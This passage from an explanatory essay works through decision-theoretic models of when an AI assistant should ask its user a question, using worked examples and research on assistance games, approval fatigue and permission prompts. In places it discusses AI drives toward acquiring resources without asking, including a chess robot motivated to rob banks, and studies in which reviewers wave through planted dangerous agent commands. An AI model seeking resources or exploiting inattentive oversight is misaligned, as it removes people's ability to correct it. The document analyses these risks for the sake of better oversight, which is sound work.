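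The paper compares two designs. In *reward learning*, one module works out what the person wants and another acts on its conclusions. Such a system can't plan to make the crust first and ask afterwards, because it finishes asking before it acts. In *assistance*, a single agent treats what the person wants as an unknown fact about the world and can plan questions along with its other actions. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which builds on this work, describes assistance as a game in which the assistant and the user share a reward function that the assistant doesn't fully know at first.

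An assistance agent can also leave out questions that are unlikely to matter. In a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah gave the example of a new household robot that asks when its owner likes to eat dinner, then what colour they would paint the house, then where they would want to hide if Martians arrived. Each answer reveals something about the owner's preferences, so a module built only to learn preferences has a reason to ask. An agent that also predicts its own future actions can work out that it will probably never need the answer about Martians, and it can ask later if their arrival becomes likely.

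Suppose a decision will arise with probability r, an answer would add v to the value of that decision, and asking would subtract c. Asking now has an expected net value of rv − c, while waiting and asking only if the decision arises has one of r(v − c), so waiting is better by (1 − r)c. If r is 1%, v is 5 and c is 0.1, asking now loses 0.05 on average and waiting gains 0.049.

These results describe an agent that plans perfectly within the model. Shah said in the interview that finding such plans is computationally intractable in general, because the agent must keep track of every reward function the person might have. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues have since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for one version of the problem, a repeated game in which the assistant observes only the human's actions, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*.

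### When asking now adds nothing

The pie is a case in which the same first step is best under every hypothesis and only the later steps differ. Suppose the utility of a two-step task is a sum, U₁(a₁, θ) + U₂(a₂, θ), and that one first step, x, gives the highest U₁ under every hypothesis. Then x is the best first step under any belief, so the agent will take it whether it asks before or afterwards. Let c₁ be the cost of asking before the step and c₂ the cost of asking after it, and let V₂ be the value of the best second action:

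Ask, then take the step: EU₁(x) + E[V₂(b′)] − c₁

Take the step, then ask: EU₁(x) + E[V₂(b′)] − c₂

The two utilities differ only by the difference in cost, so asking first adds nothing if the later question costs no more. Writing the utility as a sum also assumes that the first step doesn't change the later options or their payoffs, and using the same b′ in both lines assumes that it doesn't change the quality of the answer.

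Suppose Alice can now take calls at work. A pie with the right filling is worth 10, and one with the wrong filling is worth 4. The three fillings are equally likely, so a guess is worth 6. Calling Alice at work lowers the value by 1, and asking her at home lowers it by 0.2. If the robot doesn't start the crust until she is home, dinner is late, which lowers the value by 3.

| Plan | Expected utility |
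|---|---|
| Make the crust, then guess the filling | 6 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then make the whole pie | 6.8 |
| Phone Alice, then make the crust | 9 |
| Make the crust, then ask Alice at home | 9.8 |

Before any deduction for making it, the phone call is worth 4 compared with guessing and nothing compared with asking in the evening. An agent that compares asking now only with never asking would call Alice at work unnecessarily.

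The advantage of waiting depends on all three assumptions. If Alice is bringing guests home and asking a question then would subtract 2, the last plan is worth only 8, so the robot should phone.

Next, suppose the robot can bake the crust while it is still empty. This makes the crust crisper and raises the value of a blueberry or cherry pie to 12, but an apple pie made with that crust is worth only 4. Baking now and asking at home is worth 9.13. Phoning Alice first, then baking the crust unless she wants apple, is worth 10.33. If Alice doesn't pick up, the robot should leave the crust unbaked and ask in the evening, which is worth 9.8.

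The answer can also become less reliable. Suppose that when Alice sees the finished crust, half the time she politely says that any filling is fine, whatever she really wants. The robot then has to guess, so asking at home is worth 7.8 instead of 9.8, and calling the office is worthwhile again.

Some information becomes worthless if it comes too late. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (Shachter, 1999) shows how to calculate the value of learning the same fact before different decisions in a sequence. In one example with three decisions, one fact could be useful before the first or second but is useless before the third, because by then the decision-maker has learned something else that makes it redundant.

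### Gaining resources as a first step

Money, computing power and land are useful for many purposes. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. An agent unsure what people want might therefore find that gaining resources is the best first step under all of its hypotheses. It would then calculate that asking "Should I gain them?" is worth nothing, and gain them without asking.

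This reasoning holds only if gaining the resources is not wrong under any hypothesis with positive probability, and people's answers will still be effective afterwards.

Omohundro's argument doesn't establish the first condition because it is about what would help an agent achieve a goal, whereas a value hypothesis must also account for how the agent gets the resources and who loses them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) uses the example of a chess robot that would benefit from more computing power and money, and so has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. Hardly anyone who wants a chess robot wants it to rob banks. A person might also want the agent to use as few resources as possible. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists this wish among the unusual goals that would limit an AI's growth.

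Suppose an agent manages a town's land trust, and the residents are equally likely to want a clinic, a school or a park. The right project is worth 10 and a wrong one 2. Buying the neighbouring plot first would add 3 to any of them, so asking whether to buy it is worth nothing. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the residents want the plot left with its present owner, in which case buying it would lose 50. Without asking, the agent should still buy, but a perfect answer about the purchase is now worth 1, because it removes a 2% chance of losing 50. If the chance that the residents object were small enough, asking might not be worth the trouble.

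The second condition is easier to miss, because it can fail even when no hypothesis counts against the purchase. Leave out the 2%, and suppose the seller requires the trust to commit itself to a project when it buys. The agent can't change the project later, whatever the residents tell it. Ignoring the cost of asking, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Project still open after purchase | Purchase fixes the project |
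|---|---|---|
| Buy, then ask what to build | 13 | 7.67 |
| Don't buy, and ask what to build | 10 | 10 |
| Ask what to build, then buy | 13 | 13 |

If the agent knew that the residents wanted a clinic, it would have nothing left to ask them, so it would lose nothing if buying the plot made their answers useless. It would get 13 by buying and 10 by not buying, and the same is true for the school and the park. Buying is therefore best under each hypothesis taken alone, but an agent that doesn't know which one is true does better to leave the plot alone than to buy it and guess. Agreement among the hypotheses doesn't justify a step that removes the chance to find out which of them is right.

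The loss can be partial. Residents who have come to depend on the trust for their rent might be reluctant to contradict it, or the agent might have made promises to builders. If e is the probability that the residents' answer will still determine the project after the purchase, and the agent otherwise has to guess, buying first is worth 7.67 + 5.33e. Not buying at all is better if e is below about 44%. Even if e is 90%, asking the residents what to build is worth 0.53 more before the purchase than after it.

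An agent can have a reason to hurry. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* notes that a system which acquires resources sooner can use them for longer and can stop others from using them. In the trust's case, another buyer might take the plot while the residents decide. Waiting can therefore lose at most the 3 that the plot would add. If the purchase would lock in the project, an agent that asks first gets 10 even if another buyer is certain to take the plot, compared with 7.67 for buying it immediately.

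## Unreliable answers

A perfect answer about the folder of duplicate files is worth something however small the doubt, because it would prevent the occasional wrong deletion. But if the user can make mistakes, the answer can be worth nothing if the doubt is small enough. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user needs any of the files. Users who need some say so 90% of the time, and users who need none mistakenly say they do 10% of the time.

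When ε = 0.1%, 100 of every 100,000 such folders contain files that the user needs. The assistant receives 90 correct warnings about those and 9,990 mistaken warnings about the other 99,900. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises ε to 90 in 10,080, or about 0.9%, which is still below the 2% switching point. The assistant therefore deletes the folder even after a warning, so the question is worth nothing, although a perfect answer would be worth 0.098.

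To see where the value went, imagine an assistant that archives the folder after every warning and deletes it otherwise. Compared with deleting without asking, it gains 98 from each correct warning and loses 2 from each mistaken one:

Gain from heeding warnings = 0.9 · 98ε − 0.1 · 2(1 − ε) = 88.4ε − 0.2

As the doubt shrinks, the benefit of correct warnings shrinks in proportion, but the loss from mistaken ones stays near 0.2 because almost every user could give one. At ε = 0.1%, the benefit is about 0.09, so acting on the warnings would leave the assistant worse off by 0.11. An assistant that is free to ignore the warnings does so, and the value of the answer is exactly zero.

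Heeding warnings starts to pay when ε passes 0.2/88.4, or about 0.23%. Above the switching point, the assistant would archive without asking, so only an all-clear can change its choice. A correct all-clear gains 2 and a mistaken one loses 98:

Gain from heeding all-clears = 0.9 · 2(1 − ε) − 0.1 · 98ε = 1.8 − 11.6ε

This falls to zero at about 15.5%. The answer therefore has value only if ε starts between about 0.23% and 15.5%.

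| ε | Value of a perfect answer | Value of an answer that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 2% | 1.96 | 1.57 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 1.22 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0 |

Working in odds gives both limits more quickly. A warning is nine times as likely from a user who needs the files as from one who doesn't, so it multiplies the odds that the files are needed by nine, and an all-clear divides them by nine. The odds at the switching point are 1 to 49, so the answer has value only if the starting odds are within a factor of nine of that, between 1 to 441 and 9 to 49. At ε = 0.1% the starting odds are 1 to 999, so for the answer to have value, a warning would have to be more than about 20 times as likely from a user who needs the files.

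### Mistakes, silence and obedience

Below the switching point, mistaken warnings reduce the question's value more than forgotten files do. A user who never forgets a needed file but gives mistaken warnings 10% of the time is not worth asking at ε = 0.1%. A user who forgets half the time but never gives a mistaken warning is worth asking, and the answer has half the value of a perfect one, 0.049. "I don't know" is also fairly harmless. If 15% of users give that answer and the rest are always right, the question keeps 85% of its value.

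In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) account for unhelpful and wrong answers in a rule for a robot that has failed at a task, for example by letting an object slip. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. A correct repair has a cost of 1, and a wrong one adds 10. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of 11 − 10p. Asking first has an expected cost of 3 − 1.5p, plus the cost of the question.

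If the question is free, asking and not asking are equally good when p is about 94%, which is also how often the person's definite answers are right (80 times in 85). A robot that is surer than this does worse by asking, even for free, because under this rule it always follows a definite answer. A robot that weighed the answer against its own evidence would do no worse by asking, which is consistent with the theorem that a free answer never has negative value.

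*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that remember their users' preferences, makes the same distinction. It analyzes agents that ask and then do whatever the answer indicates. An agent that combines the answer with what it already knows makes no more errors than it would by relying on either alone, and sometimes makes fewer. A question can therefore be useful to this agent even if it is worthless to one that always follows the answer. Whether an AI system should overrule a person who might be mistaken is a separate problem that comes up again in the off-switch game.

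### The first small amount of information

The table gives the value of the answer at different levels of user accuracy, assuming ε = 0.1% and a user who is equally accurate whether or not they need the files.

| Chance that the user is right | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 95% | 0 |
| 97% | 0.035 |
| 99% | 0.077 |
| 100% | 0.098 |

Raising accuracy from a coin toss to 95% achieves nothing. From about 95.3%, each extra percentage point adds about 0.021.

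Radner and Stiglitz's 1984 result about diminishing returns is more general. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, even for an agent that can adjust its action by tiny steps. Let θ measure the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning that the answer is pure noise. Raising θ slightly from zero has two effects:

- The agent adjusts its action a little after each answer. It was already at the best action, and near a maximum a small adjustment changes the payoff by much less than its own size.
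- Some answers become slightly more likely in some states and others less likely. But at θ = 0 the agent takes the same action after every answer, so it makes no difference which one arrives.

Neither effect changes expected utility in proportion to θ, so the value of information is initially flat as θ increases from zero. The screen-brightness example fits this pattern, since an answer that shifted the belief by δ was worth δ².

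If information is worth something in larger amounts, its marginal value must rise somewhere. Someone who pays a fixed price per unit will buy either none or a substantial amount, and a slight fall in the price can move them from buying none to buying a substantial amount.

In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2002) extend the theorem to problems with infinitely many states or answers, and use counterexamples to show which conditions it needs. One condition is that the best action must change smoothly as information increases from zero. This fails for an agent that starts out undecided, because even a little information can settle the choice. At the 2% switching point, raising accuracy from 50% to 51% is worth about 0.04.

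Another condition is that a small amount of information moves beliefs only slightly. In one of Chade and Schlee's counterexamples, an answer that appears only in one state reveals that state for certain, and more information means a greater chance of seeing it, so even a tiny chance has value. The forgetful user who never gives a mistaken warning is a similar case. At ε = 0.1%, the answer is worth 0.098 times the chance that the user remembers.

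The theorem also requires that information not build up too quickly near zero, and whether this holds depends on how information is measured. Suppose a meter shows an unknown quantity multiplied by a signal strength, plus random noise. If θ is the signal strength, the theorem applies to an agent whose best action varies smoothly. But if θ is the number of repeated readings, the strength grows with the square root of θ. A hundredth of a unit then gives a tenth of the strength of a whole unit, and the first unit can have positive marginal value. Chade and Schlee prove that changing the units does not by itself remove the problem, because the cost has to be converted as well. They call their conditions strong, but conclude that increasing returns of some kind are hard to rule out in any fairly general model.

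*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends only on the information. If it holds, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value for every decision-maker. If it fails, the marginal value is positive for some set of payoffs.

Whitmeyer's *Call the Dentist!* holds the amount of information fixed and varies its form. The paper measures the amount by how far the answer is expected to move the agent's beliefs, for example by expected information gain. Even the first small amount has positive marginal value if it comes in the form most useful for the decision. In the least useful form, a small enough amount is worth exactly nothing from almost any starting belief, provided that there are finitely many states and useful actions.

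In the folder example, two answers can provide about the same amount of information but differ in value. At ε = 0.1%, an answer that is right 90% of the time provides about 0.0025 bits and is worth nothing. An answer from a user who remembers a needed file only a quarter of the time, but never gives a mistaken warning, also provides about 0.0025 bits but is worth 0.0245.

So a question that takes little effort to answer isn't always a good substitute for one that takes more. Suppose the user can glance at the folder's name, which takes 0.01 in effort and gives the right answer 95% of the time, or open the folder, which takes 0.05 and gives the right answer 99% of the time. At ε = 0.1%, the glance has no benefit, so its net value is −0.01, while opening the folder has a net value of about 0.027. An assistant that tried the glance first and found it useless would be wrong to conclude that the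 user had nothing to contribute.

The wording of a request can also make answers unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and links 31 of them to approval prompts that show a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Even a careful person can't give an informative answer if they can't see what the command will do.

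### When attention runs out

The discussion so far assumes that the user's accuracy is fixed. But people who answer many requests tend to pay less attention to each, so a question can reduce the value of later answers, in addition to the usual drawback of taking up the user's time.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, the chance is 50% at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

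Suppose an agent wants to take 100 actions. If it asks about all of them in random order, this reviewer will catch about 56% of the dangerous ones. If it asks only about the 25 that look riskiest, the reviewer will catch every dangerous action among them. Asking about only 25 is therefore safer if they include more than 56% of the dangerous actions. If the agent can't tell which actions are risky, asking about all 100 is safer.

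Turan ran the simulation on 125 sample actions, with a language model or fixed rules scoring the risk of each. With C = 25, the best policy asked about 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% for a policy that asked about every action. Turan points out that these numbers follow from the assumed decline in attention. Fitting the curve to real reviewers would require a study of people.

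Some evidence about real people comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approve 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

The August post also describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

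Anthropic was using these figures to justify making automated review the default in its own product, in place of asking the user. The testers also had less to lose than someone working on their own code. The post doesn't explain how the researchers chose when the dangerous prompt would appear, so the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between short and long sessions. Tiredness can't fully explain the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

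The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection against attacks. Anthropic had conceded in March that automated review was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action.

A fall in attention could remove all the value of asking. Suppose a user refuses 3% of harmless requests throughout a session and refuses harmful deletions at the testers' rates. For the folder at ε = 1%, asking is worth about 0.11 when the user refuses 17% of harmful deletions. When the user refuses only 5%, asking is worth exactly nothing, because a refusal is less than twice as likely for a harmful deletion as for a harmless one, and that is too weak to change the assistant's choice. A perfect answer would be worth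 0.98 in both cases.

People do much better when they expect danger. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game about approving an agent's commands. About a third of the commands were threats. Players knew to expect them and caught about two thirds on average. Their miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end, though they were also running out of time by then. They also blocked many safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files, and such false alarms weaken every warning. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to ordinary work, where threats are rare.

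Asking people less often may not be enough to improve their answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared people who were asked to approve every action in a simulated day with people who first set rules for when the agent should ask. The second group saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the assigned task, compared with 40% in the first group. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the second group saw only the requests that their own rules required the agent to ask about.

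### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

A user who approves 97% of requests may give very useful answers or useless ones. Consider 1,000 requests to delete folders, 10 of which contain files that the user needs. A user who approves 970 requests might refuse all 10 of the harmful ones and 20 harmless ones. Those refusals save 980 and lose 40, a gain of 0.94 per request. Another user who approves 970 might refuse the other 30 at random. On average, these would include only 0.3 harmful requests, so heeding the refusals would save about 29 and lose about 59. The assistant should ignore this user's answers, so asking is worth nothing.

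A high approval rate may simply mean that most requests are fine. If 97% of them are, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Judging the value of the question requires knowing which requests people refuse and how much harm each refusal prevents, which the approval rate alone doesn't show. The experiment with a planted command provides some of this information, because the researchers knew the command was dangerous.

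Yan's study has more complete data. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action separately received 18 requests, 11 for actions the task required and 7 for actions that went beyond it. They allowed 94% of the required actions and blocked about 60% of the others. A refusal was therefore about ten times as likely for an action that went beyond the task as for a required one, so it was about as informative as a warning from the user who is right 90% of the time. An approval was much weaker evidence, because it was only about 2.3 times as likely for a required action as for one that went beyond the task. An all-clear from that user is nine times as likely when the folder is safe to delete as when it isn't.

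Approval rates varied widely between requests. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some may have welcomed the call even though they hadn't asked for it, in which case approving it was not a mistake. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is probably too short to show what happens after hundreds of prompts.

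The kind of question also seems to matter. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may find a plan easier to judge, or have stronger opinions about it. Like the approval rate, though, the rejection rate doesn't show whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones.

Approvals are also poor evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. An assistant that treated every approval as a considered yes would lower its estimate of ε without good reason.

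### Answers that repeat the suggestion

Even an attentive person can give an uninformative answer if they take their opinion from the agent asking the question. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference a dataset to analyse with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Following the agent was not an error, but it meant that their answers reflected the coin toss more than their own judgment.

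Suppose a user who would otherwise be right 90% of the time goes along with the assistant's suggestion in 72% of cases, which is one way to produce a figure of 86%. If the assistant suggests deleting the folder at ε = 5%, the user's approval lowers ε only to about 3.9%. The assistant should therefore archive the folder whatever the user says, so asking is worth nothing. Asking without making the suggestion would have been worth 1.22.

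Refusals are less common than before but just as informative, because under this assumption only people who think for themselves refuse. At ε = 1%, where the assistant would otherwise delete the folder, the question is still worth 0.19, compared with 0.68 if the user always thought independently. If the assistant had suggested archiving instead, most warnings would just repeat its suggestion, and the question would be worth nothing at ε = 1% too.

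## A small chance of disagreement against the cost and delay of asking

Even a user who never makes a mistake may not be worth asking. A correct answer about the folder of duplicate files becomes less valuable as the assistant's doubt shrinks, but the user still needs the same amount of time to read the question and reply. Below some level of doubt, the answer isn't worth the user's time.

### The most an answer can be worth

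Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of 1 − ε all rank the same action, a₀, first, and that a₀ is also the best action under the agent's present belief. A perfect answer brings a gain only if a dissenting hypothesis is true, and the gain is then the difference between the best action and a₀. So

Value of a perfect answer = Σ b(θ) · [max over a of U(a, θ) − U(a₀, θ)], summed over the dissenting hypotheses

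The *loss under dissent*, L, is the size of the bracket, or the largest bracket if there are several. The probabilities in the sum add up to ε, so the sum can't exceed ε × L. No answer about the same hypotheses is worth more than a perfect one, which gives a bound on all of them:

Value of information ≤ ε × L

In the folder example, the only dissenting hypothesis is that the user needs some of the files, and L is 98. A perfect answer reaches the bound exactly, which is why, below the switching point, it was worth 98ε.

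With several dissenting hypotheses, the bound can be much larger than the sum. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance that the user needs files whose originals are gone, in which case deleting them would lose 98, and a 0.6% chance that the user would only have to download something again, which would lose 5. Then ε is 1% and the bound is 0.98 (1% of 98), but the sum is only about 0.42 (0.4% of 98 plus 0.6% of 5). If a question costs 0.5, the assistant can rule it out using the sum but not the bound.

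The bound is the probability of disagreement multiplied by L, so near-agreement alone doesn't make a question safe to skip. If the dissenting hypotheses hold 10% of the probability and L is 1, no answer is worth more than 0.1. If they hold only 0.1% but L is 980, a perfect answer is worth 0.98. An assistant that loses 0.5 by asking a question should skip the first and ask the second.

The bound still holds when a₀ is not the best action under the present belief, but it can be much too high. At ε = 5%, the assistant would archive the folder without asking, and a perfect answer is worth only 1.9, while the bound, 98ε, is 4.9. Jacob Marschak's *Economics of Information Systems* (1969) gives the exact value for two states and two actions. Each action has a "weighted regret", the probability that it is wrong times the loss if it is, and perfect information is worth the smaller of the two regrets.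 For the folder, these are 98ε for deleting and 2(1 − ε) for archiving, and they are equal at the 2% switching point.

### The range in which asking pays

Suppose having a folder safely deleted instead of archived is a gain of 2, and the user values it as much as a minute of their time. A question that takes 15 seconds to read and answer is then a loss of 0.5.

Asking is now a third option. Assuming a perfect answer, its expected utility is 10 − 2ε before the cost of asking and 9.5 − 2ε after it. That is more than deleting (10 − 100ε) if ε is above about 0.51%, and more than archiving (8) if ε is below 75%. The assistant should therefore ask if ε is between those two values, delete without asking if it is lower, and archive without asking if it is higher.

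The same calculation works for any pair of actions. If c is the cost, L₁ the loss from wrongly deleting and L₂ the loss from wrongly archiving, then asking for a perfect answer pays when

c / L₁ < ε < 1 − c / L₂

A higher cost raises the lower limit and reduces the upper one. The two limits meet at the switching point when c = 1.96, and above that cost asking is not worthwhile at any level of doubt.

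The table shows how the range changes if a wrong deletion does more damage and the question still costs 0.5.

| Loss from a wrong deletion | Delete without asking below | Switching point if asking is impossible | Archive without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.51% | 2% | 75% |
| 980 | 0.051% | 0.20% | 75% |
| 9,800 | 0.0051% | 0.020% | 75% |

Each tenfold increase in L divides the lower limit by ten. The upper limit doesn't change, because an assistant already inclined to archive asks only for the chance to gain the extra 2 from deleting, and that gain doesn't depend on how bad a wrong deletion would be.

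A small chance of catastrophe is a reason to ask only if the cautious alternative also gives up a lot. Suppose deleting the folder has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million. The expected loss, ε × L, is 10, which is more than the 3 lost by asking. This is a very good reason not to delete the folder, but the assistant can archive it instead and give up at most 2. No answer can be worth more than that, so the assistant should archive the folder without asking.

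Sometimes there is no cautious alternative. Suppose the folder contains malware unless the files are irreplaceable, and the malware will do 10 million worth of damage if anyone keeps a copy. The weighted regret of archiving is then close to 10 million, the weighted regret of deleting is still 10, and a perfect answer is worth 10. The assistant should delete if it can't ask, but if it can, it should ask even when doing so is fairly burdensome. With odds this small, the result also depends heavily on how the one-in-a-million chance was estimated, because a tenfold error in ε produces a tenfold error in the value of asking.

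Using the lower limit means accepting some mistakes. Among 1,000 folders at ε = 0.4%, a little below the limit for L = 98, about four contain files that a user needs. Deleting all 1,000 loses 392 through those four mistakes, while asking about all 1,000 loses 500, so under the rule it is better to delete them all, including the four. Anyone who finds that unacceptable probably thinks that L is larger than 98 or that the loss from each question is smaller than 0.5, and can change the figures accordingly.

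### The same rule in pattern recognition

Researchers in several fields have arrived at rules of this form, mostly while working on other problems.

In pattern recognition, a program may label an item or refuse to, usually so that a person can deal with it. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for refusing. If a wrong label loses 1 and a refusal loses c, the program should refuse whenever the probability that the most likely label is wrong exceeds c, which is ε × L > c with L equal to 1. Raising c produces fewer refusals and more errors.

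With two classes, the program refuses when the probability of the first class lies between c and 1 − c. This is the folder's range with both losses set to 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program doesn't need exact probabilities to follow this rule. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. Likewise, an assistant deciding whether to ask needs to estimate ε only well enough to tell which side of the limit it is on.

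Chow's rule uses the expected loss, which isn't always the amount an answer could save. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, separate two reasons a prediction can go wrong: the outcome may be partly random, or the program may have seen too few examples to know the pattern. Under their rule, the program refuses to predict only if its expected shortfall against an ideal predictor that knows the true parameters of the process is greater than the cost. This shortfall is exactly what a perfect answer about the parameters would be worth.

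The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. In Franc and Paplham's running example, the program predicts a noisy quantity y from an input x, and its loss is the square of its error. Most inputs are near x = 0, where the noise alone produces an expected loss of 2.66. If refusing carries a loss of 1, the program refuses there under Chow's rule, even with a perfect model of the process. Under Franc and Paplham's rule, it can predict once it has enough examples to estimate the average y well, because learning more wouldn't reduce the noise.

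The second comparison is the relevant one for an assistant deciding whether to ask its user. An assistant booking one of two equally reliable couriers may expect a substantial loss from late parcels, but the user doesn't know which van will break down, so that loss is no reason to ask which one to book.

### Testing thresholds in medicine

A doctor who suspects a disease can treat it, leave it alone or order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease that separate these choices. A test is worthwhile only when the probability lies between the *testing threshold* and the higher *test-treatment threshold*. Below the first, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the second, the doctor should treat without testing.

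Their test can be wrong, and it can also harm the patient. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* writes the thresholds with both features included. Let b be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and h the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Let s be the chance that the test detects the disease when it is present, f the chance of a false alarm, and c the test's cost and harm combined. Then

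Testing threshold = (f·h + c) / (f·h + s·b)

Test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f)·h − c) / ((1 − f)·h + (1 − s)·b)

The formulas apply to the folder if needing the files is treated as the disease and archiving as the treatment, which makes b 98 and h 2. For a user who is right 90% of the time, a free question has value when ε is between about 0.23% and 15.5%. If the question costs 0.5, it is worth asking only when ε is between 0.79% and 11.2%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, which applies the method to tuberculosis, describes a test as splitting the single treatment threshold into two. Here, the 2% switching point splits into 0.79% and 11.2%.

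Many tests return a number or a grade instead of a positive or negative. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that using the 1980 formulas for such tests leads doctors to test too little. The formulas assume that s and f are fixed, but the best cutoff between a positive and a negative result depends on how likely the disease was before the test.

An assistant that reduces every reply to a yes or a no can make the same error. Suppose 80% of users who need the files reply "definitely", 10% "possibly" and 10% "no", while the figures for users who don't need them are 1%, 9% and 90%. If the assistant treats both "definitely" and "possibly" as warnings, the replies are again right 90% of the time, and at a cost of 0.5 it won't ask when ε is below 0.79%. If it heeds only "definitely", false alarms fall from 10% to 1% and the lower limit falls to about 0.66%. At ε =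 0.7%, the question is worth about 0.42 to the first assistant and 0.53 to the second, so only the second should ask.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the version closest to today's AI assistants. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email its user opened in Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

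Horvitz gives each of these one utility for a user who wants the service and another for a user who doesn't. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern Horvitz describes as typical. Asking is a little worse than acting when the user wants the service and much better when the user doesn't.

| Response | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
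| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With these figures, LookOut should do nothing if the probability is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 75%, and act if it is higher. Once a designer has worked out the two thresholds, the program only has to check where its estimate falls. LookOut also let users set the thresholds themselves, which implies a view about utilities even if the user never thinks in those terms. For example, if a user tells the folder assistant to ask whenever its doubt is above 1%, and would count being asked as a loss of 0.5, they are behaving as if a wrong deletion loses 50.

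The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. If the user is busy and any question is worth 0.1 less, asking is best only between 37.5% and 62.5%. If it is worth 0.2 less, the range disappears, and the program should act above 50% and do nothing below. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else. This raises the threshold for acting without a question, which can widen the range where asking is best.

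When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a proposed meeting, it displayed the relevant week and let the user choose the day. Like archiving the folder, this was a safe compromise that avoided both a question and a bad guess.

### What a question costs

Dong and colleagues take the simplest approach, a fixed penalty per question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the penalty on message length in their experiments. A message has no penalty up to a word limit (100 words for the assistant, 50 for the user), and the penalty then rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. This discourages long messages, but even a badly timed question has no penalty if both it and the reply are short.

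*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the burden of asking into three parts. Notifying the person interrupts them, answering takes their time, and the task loses some value in every period it remains unfinished. In the model, the person is available only some of the time. If the chance that they are available is one half in each period, an agent with nothing else to do waits two periods on average. An agent may also find the missing detail in existing records and withdraw its question, in which case it has interrupted the person but hasn't taken the time they would need to answer.

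The costs of interrupting, answering and waiting matter separately because they affect different decisions. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the missing detail, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. Each search costs 0.1, an answer costs 1, and each period of delay costs 1. The best policy is to ask immediately if the interruption costs 1.5 or less. If it costs 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches, and if it costs 60, only after six. Once the agent has asked, the interruption is a sunk cost, so however large it was, the agent should keep searching while the person is unavailable, up to a total of five failures.

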